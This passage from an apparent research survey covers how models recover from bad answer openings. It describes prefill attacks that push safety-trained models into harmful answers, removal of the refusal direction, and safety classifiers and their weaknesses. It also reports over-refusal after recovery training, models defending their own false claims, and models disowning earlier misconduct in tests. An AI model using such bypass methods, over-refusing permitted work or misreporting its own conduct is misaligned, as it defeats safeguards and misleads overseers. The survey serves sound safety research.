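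Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89% on average. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off rose from 11.7% to 86.8% accuracy, slightly above its 84.3% with reasoning on. A similar addition helped the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested much less. Adding "wait" or "however" after the opening of a failed solution regained at most 9.2 points. Those models already reconsider often without a prompt. The openings also came from problems that were hard for them, whereas many of Tsui's errors are slips that the model can fix once it starts checking.

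The main reason to be careful with tests that use imposed prefixes is that a model's own errors often come from something it doesn't know or can't work out, and then checking won't help. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests that looking again won't fix most of the errors a model leaves uncorrected. These figures aren't recovery rates, because the collection excludes every error that a model had already corrected.

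The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Most have public weights, because few companies let outsiders write into a model's reasoning. Newer models may well recover more often. Liao and colleagues expected models to solve LaBoR soon, so they designed it so researchers could automatically rebuild it with harder questions.

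## Refusals that follow a harmful-sounding opening

A model that begins to go along with a harmful request can still refuse a sentence later. How often it refuses depends heavily on its safety training, which in many models affects little beyond the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this problem *shallow safety alignment*. They and most later researchers tested it by supplying the start of the answer, so the refusal rates they measured may not hold for openings that a model writes itself.

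### What safety training changes

Qi and colleagues compared two models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their *base* versions, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. At every position in those answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of the two versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

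D(k) = sum over tokens v of P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and Q(v) is the probability that the base model gives it. D is zero where the two models' probabilities are the same. If only two tokens were possible, and the trained model gave a refusing word 95% while the base model gave it 5%, D would be 2.65.

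D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

In a second test, Qi and colleagues began base models' answers with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without this opening, and to 2.1% when its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start to decline usually go on declining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

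The chain rule shows what this leaves out. If h is a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then:

Pr(h | request) = Pr(h₁ | request) × Pr(rest of h | request, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second could still be 1, in which case the model would always complete the harmful answer if something made it write the first token.

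Ordinary training does little to correct the second factor. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through a sentence. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model almost never produces a bad start it could learn to recover from.

### Training on examples that recover

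Qi and colleagues' remedy was to write the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimises:

0.2 × average of −log Pr(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens) + 0.8 × average of −log Pr(usual answer | harmless request)

The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second keeps its answers to harmless requests as they were. With 256 harmful examples, the effect on Llama 2 was large:

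| Length of imposed prefix | Harmful answers before recovery training | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Before the extra training, the first five tokens of a harmful opening caused most of the increase in harmful answers, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5% after the extra training.

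Recovery training can also make a model refuse too much. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested five models on 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, before and after the training. The share of questions answered fell from 98% to 26% for Llama 3 8B, from 72% to 30% for Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 40% for Gemma 2 2B. It did not fall for the two largest models. The sample is small, but drops this large are not due to chance.

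The protection also weakens as the imposed prefix gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens and checked whether a refusal appeared in the next 50. On one set of requests, models without recovery training went from refusing almost everything to refusing less than 10% after 25 imposed tokens. A Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training still refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. That is a substantial gain with a prefix five times as long as the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' examples, but still far from reliable. Just fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions largely undid the gain, cutting the model's refusal rate after 100 imposed tokens from 90% to 10%.

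These refusal rates look much worse than the results in the table, where at least 43% of Llama 2's answers were not harmful even before recovery training. The two studies used different models and different measures. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal, for example if it is vague. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, so they would miss a harmless continuation without those phrases, or a refusal that came after the first 50 tokens.

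### Restoring the refusal during the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* doesn't require retraining the model. Chat software places a marker before each answer to show that the model's turn has begun. Because refusals in the training data come straight after this marker, the model is more likely to refuse there than in the middle of a paragraph. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the program copies the conversation, inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

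With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 imposed tokens. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 imposed tokens. Gemma 2 9B, without recovery training, refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 tokens.

A second version uses a probe to read the model's internal activity at the inserted marker, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. It caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at every length tested, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report these stops as refusals too, but the model has not recovered, because the program has cut it off. The probe is doing boundary detection, and its success shows that the model's activity can reveal that the text is harmful while the model goes on writing it. Similarly, the reasoning models in the previous section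 continued text that they could recognise as irrelevant.

A late refusal can't undo what the user has already read, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful text may get through before the next check.

### Making refusal harder to switch off

Two other defences change the model itself. Both rely on the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that is strong when the model refuses. Removing this pattern makes many models comply with harmful requests, and some attacks work by weakening it.

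In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found, as Qi and colleagues had, that the share of harmful answers rose with the length of the imposed prefix. Their method, DeepRefusal, trains the model on recovery examples that have harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, and randomly removes the refusal direction at different layers and tokens. The model therefore has to learn to refuse even when its usual refusal mechanism is partly missing. They report that this cut the success rate of six kinds of attack by about 95%.

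Coalson and Hong go further and try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. They find one refusal direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another, remove both, and train again, continuing this way for ten rounds. They call the result *fail-closed*, by analogy with safety equipment that defaults to denial when a part breaks.

The training used no imposed openings, but Coalson and Hong tested the trained models with openings of 5 to 25 tokens. Averaged over five models and all the lengths, the share of harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. That average describes none of the models well. Three of them gave harmful answers at most 5.5% of the time, while Llama 3 8B still did so 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The four models other than Llama 3 8B averaged about 6%.

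Llama 3 8B had also been the most resistant of the five to attacks that worked through the user's message. Those attacks had an average success rate of 0.5% against it. A model that rarely starts a harmful answer can therefore still be very bad at abandoning one. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on imposed openings.

### Discarding a bad start

All the refusals discussed so far leave the harmful opening in the answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to write a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe and then start again. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake, but the software removes that text from the final answer.

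The training has two stages. In the first, a safety classifier finds an unsafe opening in a harmful answer, and the model learns to follow it with a reset and a safe answer. In the second, the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer resetting over continuing after an unsafe opening, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and writing an unsafe one. The first stage alone did little because the models rarely used the reset afterwards.

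After both stages, the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for a Llama model and from 10.6% to 6.1% for a Gemma model. These tests are especially useful here because the models wrote their own openings. But the Llama model reset on 49.9% of the requests, and the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.3%, so most of the resets were probably unnecessary. Zhang, Chi and colleagues agree that some followed safe openings.

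An unnecessary reset does much less harm than a wrongful stop, since the user still gets an answer. On these requests, the first word the user would keep arrived about a second later on average, and the system's useful output per second fell by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

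Starting again also throws away any good text before the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes that the model write one token that names the type of violation and another that sets how far to go back, so it can keep the acceptable part of the answer.

### Imposed openings and a model's own

In ordinary use, the share of harmful answers depends on two quantities:

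harmful answers = Pr(bad start) × (1 − recovery rate after a bad start)

The recovery rate here is an average over the bad starts the model writes itself, weighted by how often it writes each one. An experiment with imposed prefixes instead averages over openings that someone else chose. If a model starts badly on 2% of harmful requests and recovers from half of those starts, it gives harmful answers to 1% of the requests. A test that imposed much worse openings might find a recovery rate of 5%. That rate would be correct for those openings, but applying it to the model's own bad starts would overestimate the share of harmful answers at 1.9%.

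Qi and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between a model's own openings and imposed ones. Without an imposed prefix, about 13 of Llama 2's 330 answers began with something other than its two usual refusal phrases, and none of the 330 was harmful. After five imposed tokens, 42.1% of its answers were harmful. Gemma, also without a prefix, began about 11 answers without its usual phrase, and about seven of all its answers were harmful. Those seven probably all came from the 11, since Gemma gave no harmful answers after an imposed refusal opening. If so, about two-thirds of its unusual openings led to harmful answers, which is no better than Llama 2's rate after imposed openings. The numbers are tiny, and Llama 2's 13 unusual openings may have been refusals in other words, but these figures give no reason to assume that a model always recovers more easily from its own openings.

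Imposed openings could be either harder or easier to recover from than openings a model writes itself. They can be harder because they are more extreme. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took theirs from a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave, whose harmful answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. A safety-trained model would hardly ever write such a text. But a model might also reject an imposed opening more easily because it can detect that it did not write the words.

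Some models react differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the *entropy* of their next-token predictions, which is higher when a model is less certain. Every model's entropy was lowest when the answers were its own. The effect was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion, so it may matter less for the small models in many of the defence papers.

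G. and Lindsey's experiment with topics shows that text can be out of place in a model's answer even if the same model wrote it. When a chat model is asked to think of a food and describe it, it has usually chosen one before it writes the first word. G. and Lindsey started the answer with "Haggis is", which the same model had written in reply to a request about haggis, and the model's later predictions became less certain. They conclude that a model behaves differently after an imposed opening than it does naturally. Their measurements don't show whether it would refuse more or less often, and the models they tested were well behind the best available.

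Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing against the model's usual choice, then measured how often the model said, when asked, that the text was not its own (*detection*) and how often it returned to its usual choice (*resistance*). Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time.

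Detection and resistance had almost no correlation across the models (0.08). Mismatched style mainly affected detection, while conflict with the model's usual choice mainly affected resistance. This matters for the safety tests because a model that recovers from an imposed opening may be reacting only to the opening's content. If so, it might also recover from its own bad openings, and the tests would be a reasonable guide. The tests mislead if the model recovers only because it detected the tampering.

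That possibility is most serious in tests where the evaluator gives the model a record in which its earlier turns contain serious misconduct, and checks whether it carries on. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards who had written those turns, it denied writing 88% of them. They warn that such tests could make a model look safer than it is, because it might still continue misconduct that it recognised as its own.

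The 88% is hard to interpret, however, because Wang and colleagues had no examples of serious misconduct that the model had really committed, so they couldn't check whether it would disown those too. In a separate test on programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue altered conversations, almost none remarked on the change, and only the two Claude Opus models ever did. These results give little reason to think that noticing the change explains most recoveries, though a model may notice it without saying so.

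### Unsafe-sounding reasoning and safe answers

Reasoning text lets researchers study openings that a model wrote itself. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be safe, meaning a refusal. They compared people, language models and text classifiers, which all used the words, with a probe that used the model's internal activity.

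Their accuracy measure, F1, treats safe answers as the class to find:

F1 = 2 × safe answers called safe / (2 × safe answers called safe + unsafe answers called safe + safe answers called unsafe)

For a seven-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judge that the probe needs about half of the reasoning to be reliable. Random guessing at the right rate scored 27 in their main test of a similar model, so the probe achieved nearly half of its improvement over guessing before the model began reasoning. Its predictions evidently depended partly on the request itself, much as a probe for correctness can detect hard questions.

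An F1 in the high seventies still allows many mistakes. In that main test, about 27% of answers were safe. Suppose the same is true of 1,000 answers, F1 is 77, and the probe makes equal numbers of the two kinds of error. It then mislabels about 62 of the 270 safe answers and about 62 of the 730 unsafe ones. A program that stopped every answer the probe labeled unsafe would stop 23% of the safe answers and let through 8% of the unsafe ones. At an F1 of 50, those shares would rise to 50% and 18%.

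The judges that read the text did worse. For a similar seven-billion-parameter model, most scored around 50 after reading all the reasoning, about the same as the probe scored with none of it. They made mistakes in both directions, because some reasoning that sounded unsafe led to a refusal and some that sounded safe led to a harmful answer. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not help, and then helped. People who studied 100 labelled examples did worse than people who saw none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

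Chan and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often fails to reflect how the model reaches its answer. Another explanation is that a model that has argued both for and against helping may be undecided, so the same reasoning could end either way. In that case, no judge could predict every answer correctly. The text was also more informative in some models than in others. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a text classifier scored 66 and the probe 75. With a small Llama model, one text classifier beat the probe on a measure that covers all possible cutoffs, although the probe had the higher F1.

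A probe trained only on complete reasoning predicted later outcomes better than probes trained to look ahead. It seems to detect whether the model is currently inclined to refuse, which predicts the outcome when that inclination seldom changes. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model largely decides early whether to refuse, and that its later reasoning mostly elaborates on that decision. Part of the score comes from the request alone, which is also consistent with this explanation.

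These models had lost some of their safety training when developers trained them further on mathematics and science, and every test request was harmful. In ordinary use, most requests are harmless and unsafe answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe and the probe still flagged 23% of safe answers, it would stop about 250 safe answers for every unsafe one it caught. The probe might make far fewer mistakes on plainly harmless requests, but Chan and colleagues did not test any.

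## Hedges, apologies and confident first words

Many answers open with words that suggest how good the rest will be without settling it. Suppose a user asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and whether it is worth going to court. The answer might begin in several ways:

- "I think the landlord has to return it" is a hedge, which may report real uncertainty.
- "Sure, happy to help!" is a polite formula.
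- "I'm not a lawyer, but" is a disclaimer, and a full answer often follows.
- "I can't say whether you would win, but" is the start of a partial refusal.
- "No" is an early commitment, which the model must then support or take back.

### Hedges and accuracy

No study appears to have measured how answers that open with a hedge turn out. The closest evidence, from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), covers hedges anywhere in an answer. The researchers asked five models with public weights 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the researchers still found that models hedged more when they were wrong.

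A hedge is therefore a weak warning that an answer is wrong. The models attempted about 1,169 answers, and about 518 were wrong. Rejecting every hedged answer would discard about 72 right answers and leave 390 wrong ones, so the error rate would fall only from 44% to 40%. When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to questions with nothing missing.

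Hedges can be more informative in a system designed to produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that words claims from the model's memory at one of three levels of certainty. With both language models tested, the claims became less accurate as the wording became less certain.

The same words can also open a request for missing information rather than a hedged answer. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers. The raters agreed with each other, but the study's rules treated such requests as abstentions. A later check reclassified 247 of the 1,420 replies as abstentions.

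### How judges react to opening words

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether expressions of confidence or doubt change how language models grade answers. The researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but", leaving the facts unchanged. Five models then judged each answer against a reference answer.

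Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without an added phrase, 90.1% with a confident phrase and 47.8% with a hedge. The much larger Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8%, 94.4% and 91.8%. Human judges showed no such bias. When model judges compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to the weaker model.

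These judges rated plain statements highest and hedged ones lowest, so adding confident phrases did not help. The added phrases often, but not always, came first, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of openings. Newer judges may also be less affected by such phrases.

Marking down the hedges was a mistake here, because the judges could see the right answer. But a judge that has seen only the opening should lower its forecast somewhat after a hedge. At the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, it should raise its estimate of the chance of an error from 44% to 64%.

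A judge can also penalise an opening that contains almost no information. In Nikulkov's capital-of-Italy example, described earlier, the score for "It is Rome" fell before the last word and then rose sharply. The reward model gave its highest final score to "Rome" alone, and Nikulkov interprets the drop as a preference for direct answers.

That could explain why the longer answer finished lower, but it doesn't explain the sharp rise. If a model follows "It is" with "Rome" 99% of the time, V after "It is" already depends almost entirely on answers that say "Rome", so adding the word should hardly change V. But the reward model learned from pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer, and wrong endings may have been much more common in those pairs than in a good model's own answers.

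A drop in the score is easier to justify when the new words bring a real risk of error. The score also fell when the answer continued "Rome, also known as", and it partly recovered after the correct ending, "The Eternal City". When the answer ended with "The City of Love" instead, the addition lowered the score.

### The first token and the written answer

Polite openings cause problems for a common way of testing models on multiple-choice questions. The software compares the option letters' probabilities as the first token and records the most likely letter as the model's answer, even if the model's most likely first word is "Sure" or the start of a refusal.

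*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option to which each model gave the highest first-token probability with the answer it then wrote. On opinion questions, the two differed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained without them.

The gap also affected scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when judged by its written answers and 34.9% by the first-token method. For Mixtral, whose two answers differed on only 9.0% of questions, the scores were 66.3% and 65.9%.

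The first token was also more easily influenced by the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, found that written answers were also more stable when the researchers altered the questions. The two methods were about equally stable only in Mistral, the one tested model whose first token usually matched its written answer.

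In short factual answers, the first token is often part of the answer itself. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin a correct answer. This total was at least 20% for 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama 3.1 70B.

Yeom and colleagues conclude that models often produce a wrong answer although the right one was available. This gives the models too much credit in about four-fifths of these cases, where the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was always going to name the singer.

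In the remaining fifth, a wrong first token was more probable than a right one. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and a third possible beginning shared about half the probability, but the model picked "Mos" because it had 31%, more than any of them alone. Among these failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 31% in the smallest Qwen model to 57% in the largest. In base models, which had no training to follow instructions, it stayed near 30% at every size. Training to follow instructions evidently raises the probability of the first word even when that word is wrong.

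### Defending a wrong first word

An early "Yes" or "No" can do more damage than a wrong name, because the model usually goes on to explain it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. These questions are hard to answer without working through several steps, yet the models' first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time.

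When the first word was wrong, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, but recognised in a separate query that 13 is not a factor. When asked separately about their own false claims, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang, Press and colleagues use the term *snowballing* for a model making a false claim to stay consistent with an earlier mistake.

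GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, but that figure is a poor measure of its general ability. The correct answer was "Yes" to every question about primes and "No" to all the others, so a model that tended to answer "No" about primes and "Yes" to the rest would fail nearly all of them. The evidence on snowballing is stronger because it concerns what the models wrote after a mistake.

Asking the models to think step by step helped a lot. Their error rate was zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately, so the early mistake was now in the reasoning instead of the first word.

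Later studies of models that reason before answering suggest that a commitment can form before any visible "Yes" or "No":

- *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the reasoning began. Changing that activity could change the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one.
- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the relevant activity reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test.
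- *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave one model a question about whether to walk or drive. It chose wrongly in 85% to 100% of runs in every condition, with or without reasoning. Nine of its ten right answers came with reasoning switched on, so reasoning helped slightly.

The last result covers a single model and question, and the other two don't show how often a model changes its answer without interference. Reasoning probably helps most when the question needs working out, as with the flights, and less when the model already has a strong but wrong answer.

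An output that starts cautiously can still end in a confident wrong answer. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a model declined to answer after brief reasoning because it was unsure. When it reasoned for longer, it again began uncertainly but gradually became confident in a wrong answer. On a set of short factual questions, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through brief reasoning and 17.2% of the way through long reasoning.

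A wrong first answer can still be useful if the system treats it as a guess. *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026) had small models answer quickly, then search a knowledge base for evidence for and against that answer. The wrong answer was often closely related to the right one, so it gave the search a good place to start.

### Counting refusals by their first words

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts some helpful answers as refusals. For example, an answer that starts with "I'm sorry to hear that your flight was cancelled" may go on to give clear instructions for getting a refund.

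*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with lists of refusal openings tailored to seven models. When the models always picked the most likely token, the lists missed 715 of 8,512 refusals, or 8%. They missed 20% for one Qwen model and under 3% for a Llama model. The lists wrongly matched at most 1.9% of non-refusals. A cruder list would probably do worse, because the researchers kept only learned phrases that were at least 98% precise.

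Sampling made the list miss more refusals. For the same Qwen model, the list matched 76% of refusals of harmful requests at a temperature of 1 and 51% at a temperature of 2. A researcher who used only the list could mistake this change in wording for a loss of safety.

Most of the missed refusals began by deflecting ("I understand you're looking for"), objecting to the request, or declining in words that weren't on the list. Only 31 began as if the model would comply and then refused, and in 29 of those the refusal came before any of the requested content. Counts of late refusals after openings that the models wrote themselves are rare. This one leaves out the answers that opened willingly and went on to comply, so it doesn't give a recovery rate. It also misses any refusals that would have come after 128 tokens, where the answers were cut off.

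A judge that reads the full text avoids many of these errors, but it needs rules for mixed answers. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, had Claude Opus 4.7 label 9,376 answers under written rules. Under these rules, a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content counts as compliance, as does a fictional story with the same details. A *sanitised* answer, which stays on topic but omits the details that would make it usable, counts as a refusal even though the model never declined.

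If a harmless request lacks necessary information and the model only asks for it, the answer is *ambiguous*. Ambiguous answers stay in the total but count as neither compliance nor refusal, so they lower both rates. Most of the 9,376 answers were limited to 128 tokens, so even this judge sometimes received only the opening of an answer.

Other studies draw the lines elsewhere. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) asks only whether the answer fulfils at least part of the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) looks for any sentence in which the model says it cannot or will not do the task. The same answers therefore get different labels:

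| Source | Disclaimer, then the content | "I can't", then the content | Evasive remarks only | Clarifying question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kondor | Complied | Complied | Refused | Ambiguous |
| *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* | Complied | Complied | Refused | Refused |
| *Which Words a Model Fears* | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |

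Researchers also disagree about how to classify partial refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels partial compliance separately. *CompOrca* (2026), a project that labels training data, counts an answer as compliant if it declines one part of a request but delivers the substance. CompOrca's annotators judge only the visible part of a cut-off answer, so they would probably label the landlord answer a refusal if it stopped after "I can't say whether you would win, but", even if the next sentence would have explained the user's rights.

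## Classifiers that watch an answer as it is written

A streaming classifier scores an unfinished answer after every token, or every few tokens, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Developers usually build one by giving a language model a small extra output layer that turns the model's internal activity at each token into a score. This lets the classifier read each token only once. A classifier built for complete answers has to start again from the beginning at every check, so checking a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens would mean reading 16,896 tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports a simulation in which the computing time for this repeated reading grew much faster with answer length than it did for the Qwen team's streaming classifier.

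### Hundreds of chances for a false alarm

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers. When it judged each answer once, at the end, it caught 92.3% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. When it judged the growing text after every token, it caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 36.8%. Three smaller classifiers also raised more false alarms on partial text. In this test, false alarms were a bigger problem than the one Li and colleagues had warned about, that such classifiers stop harmful answers late.

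Part of the reason is the number of checks. Suppose a classifier has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token. Over 400 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% if errors are independent. Errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a long answer still gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm.

The simplest remedy is to wait for more than one flagged token. The Qwen team's classifier flags an answer only after two unsafe tokens in a row. Li and colleagues' classifier, the *streaming content monitor* (SCM), stops an answer after k tokens it judges harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were actually harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers it caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for filtering children's content and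 a larger one for customer service.

### One opening and four training targets

Waiting for a second alarm helps, but the results also depend on what the classifier has learned to predict. Suppose the book club from the first section wants a streaming classifier that stops spoilers. Two of the classifier's training answers begin "The last chapter explains how it was done." One then names the culprit, and the other offers to go through the clues. The shared opening contains no spoiler, but when the developers have language models complete it 16 times, six completions name the culprit.

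In training, the classifier needs a target score for this opening. Developers have set such targets in at least four ways:

- Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models giving out dangerous information about weapons. They give every prefix the label of the finished text.
- The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard-Stream, from October 2025, learns to recognise the first token at which the text is already unsafe.
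- StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, learns the average harm of rollouts from each prefix.
- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, return to the label of the finished text, but give much more weight to tokens where the classifier is confident of harm.

The book-club opening would end up with quite different scores:

| Training target | In the answer with the spoiler | In the answer without it | Score the classifier learns |
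|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the finished text | 1 | 0 | 50%, or less with a running maximum |
| First unsafe token | 0 | 0 | Close to 0% |
| Average harm of rollouts | 0.38 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Label of the finished text, weighted towards alarms | 1, with almost no weight | 0 | Close to 0% |

### Forecasts from labels and from rollouts

Sharma and colleagues' training minimises:

λ × next-token loss + sum over prefixes of −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

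Here y is 1 if the finished text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p is the predicted probability of harm at that prefix. The term in the sum, called *cross-entropy*, is small when p is close to y. The next-token loss, the usual loss for predicting text, keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

When the book-club opening appears once with a label of 1 and once with a label of 0, the total loss is lowest if the classifier predicts p = 50%. Over many examples the labels average out, as they did for Gao and colleagues' models, so a classifier trained by copying the final label back to the unfinished text learns to forecast how likely the finished answer is to be labeled 1.

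This averaging weakens Kavumba and colleagues' objection that copied labels mark openings such as "The" as harmful. The more serious problem is that the average depends on the training set. If half of the training texts are harmful, the score for "The" will be near 50%, far too high for ordinary use. The 2025 output classifier also read only the answer, not the user's question, so it had little other information at the first word.

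StreamGuard's training replaces y with an estimate made separately for each prefix:

target = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₆) / 16

Each h is a safety classifier's harm score, from 0 to 1, for one completed answer. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models write four completions each. At the last token, the answer is complete, so the target is the actual answer's label.

This is an estimate of V, with harm in place of quality. Averaging 16 rollouts also makes the target much less noisy than a single label. For the book-club opening, where about 38% of completions are harmful, it reduces the standard deviation from 48 percentage points to 12.

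The rollouts take a lot of compute, so Kavumba and colleagues label the early tokens of long answers densely and the later ones sparsely. They could probably have used fewer labels, since a version with a label at only about every eighth token stopped harmful answers just as promptly.

StreamGuard flags an answer when two scores in a row exceed 50%. If its scores are accurate forecasts, nearly half of the answers it stops at just over 50% would have ended harmlessly. A higher threshold would reduce these wrongful stops but let more harmful text through before the stop.

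### Marking the first unsafe token

The Qwen team combined rollouts with a second check to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe:

1. At each token of an answer already labelled harmful, several language models complete the text from there.
2. A version of Qwen3Guard for complete answers rates the results. The prefix meets the first condition if at least 85% of them are "unsafe" or "controversial", a label for content on which reasonable standards differ.
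3. A large Qwen model judges the existing text by itself, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The prefix meets the second condition if this judge finds it unsafe.
4. The first token that meets both conditions becomes the boundary. All earlier tokens get the label "safe". The boundary token and everything after it get the label of the whole answer.

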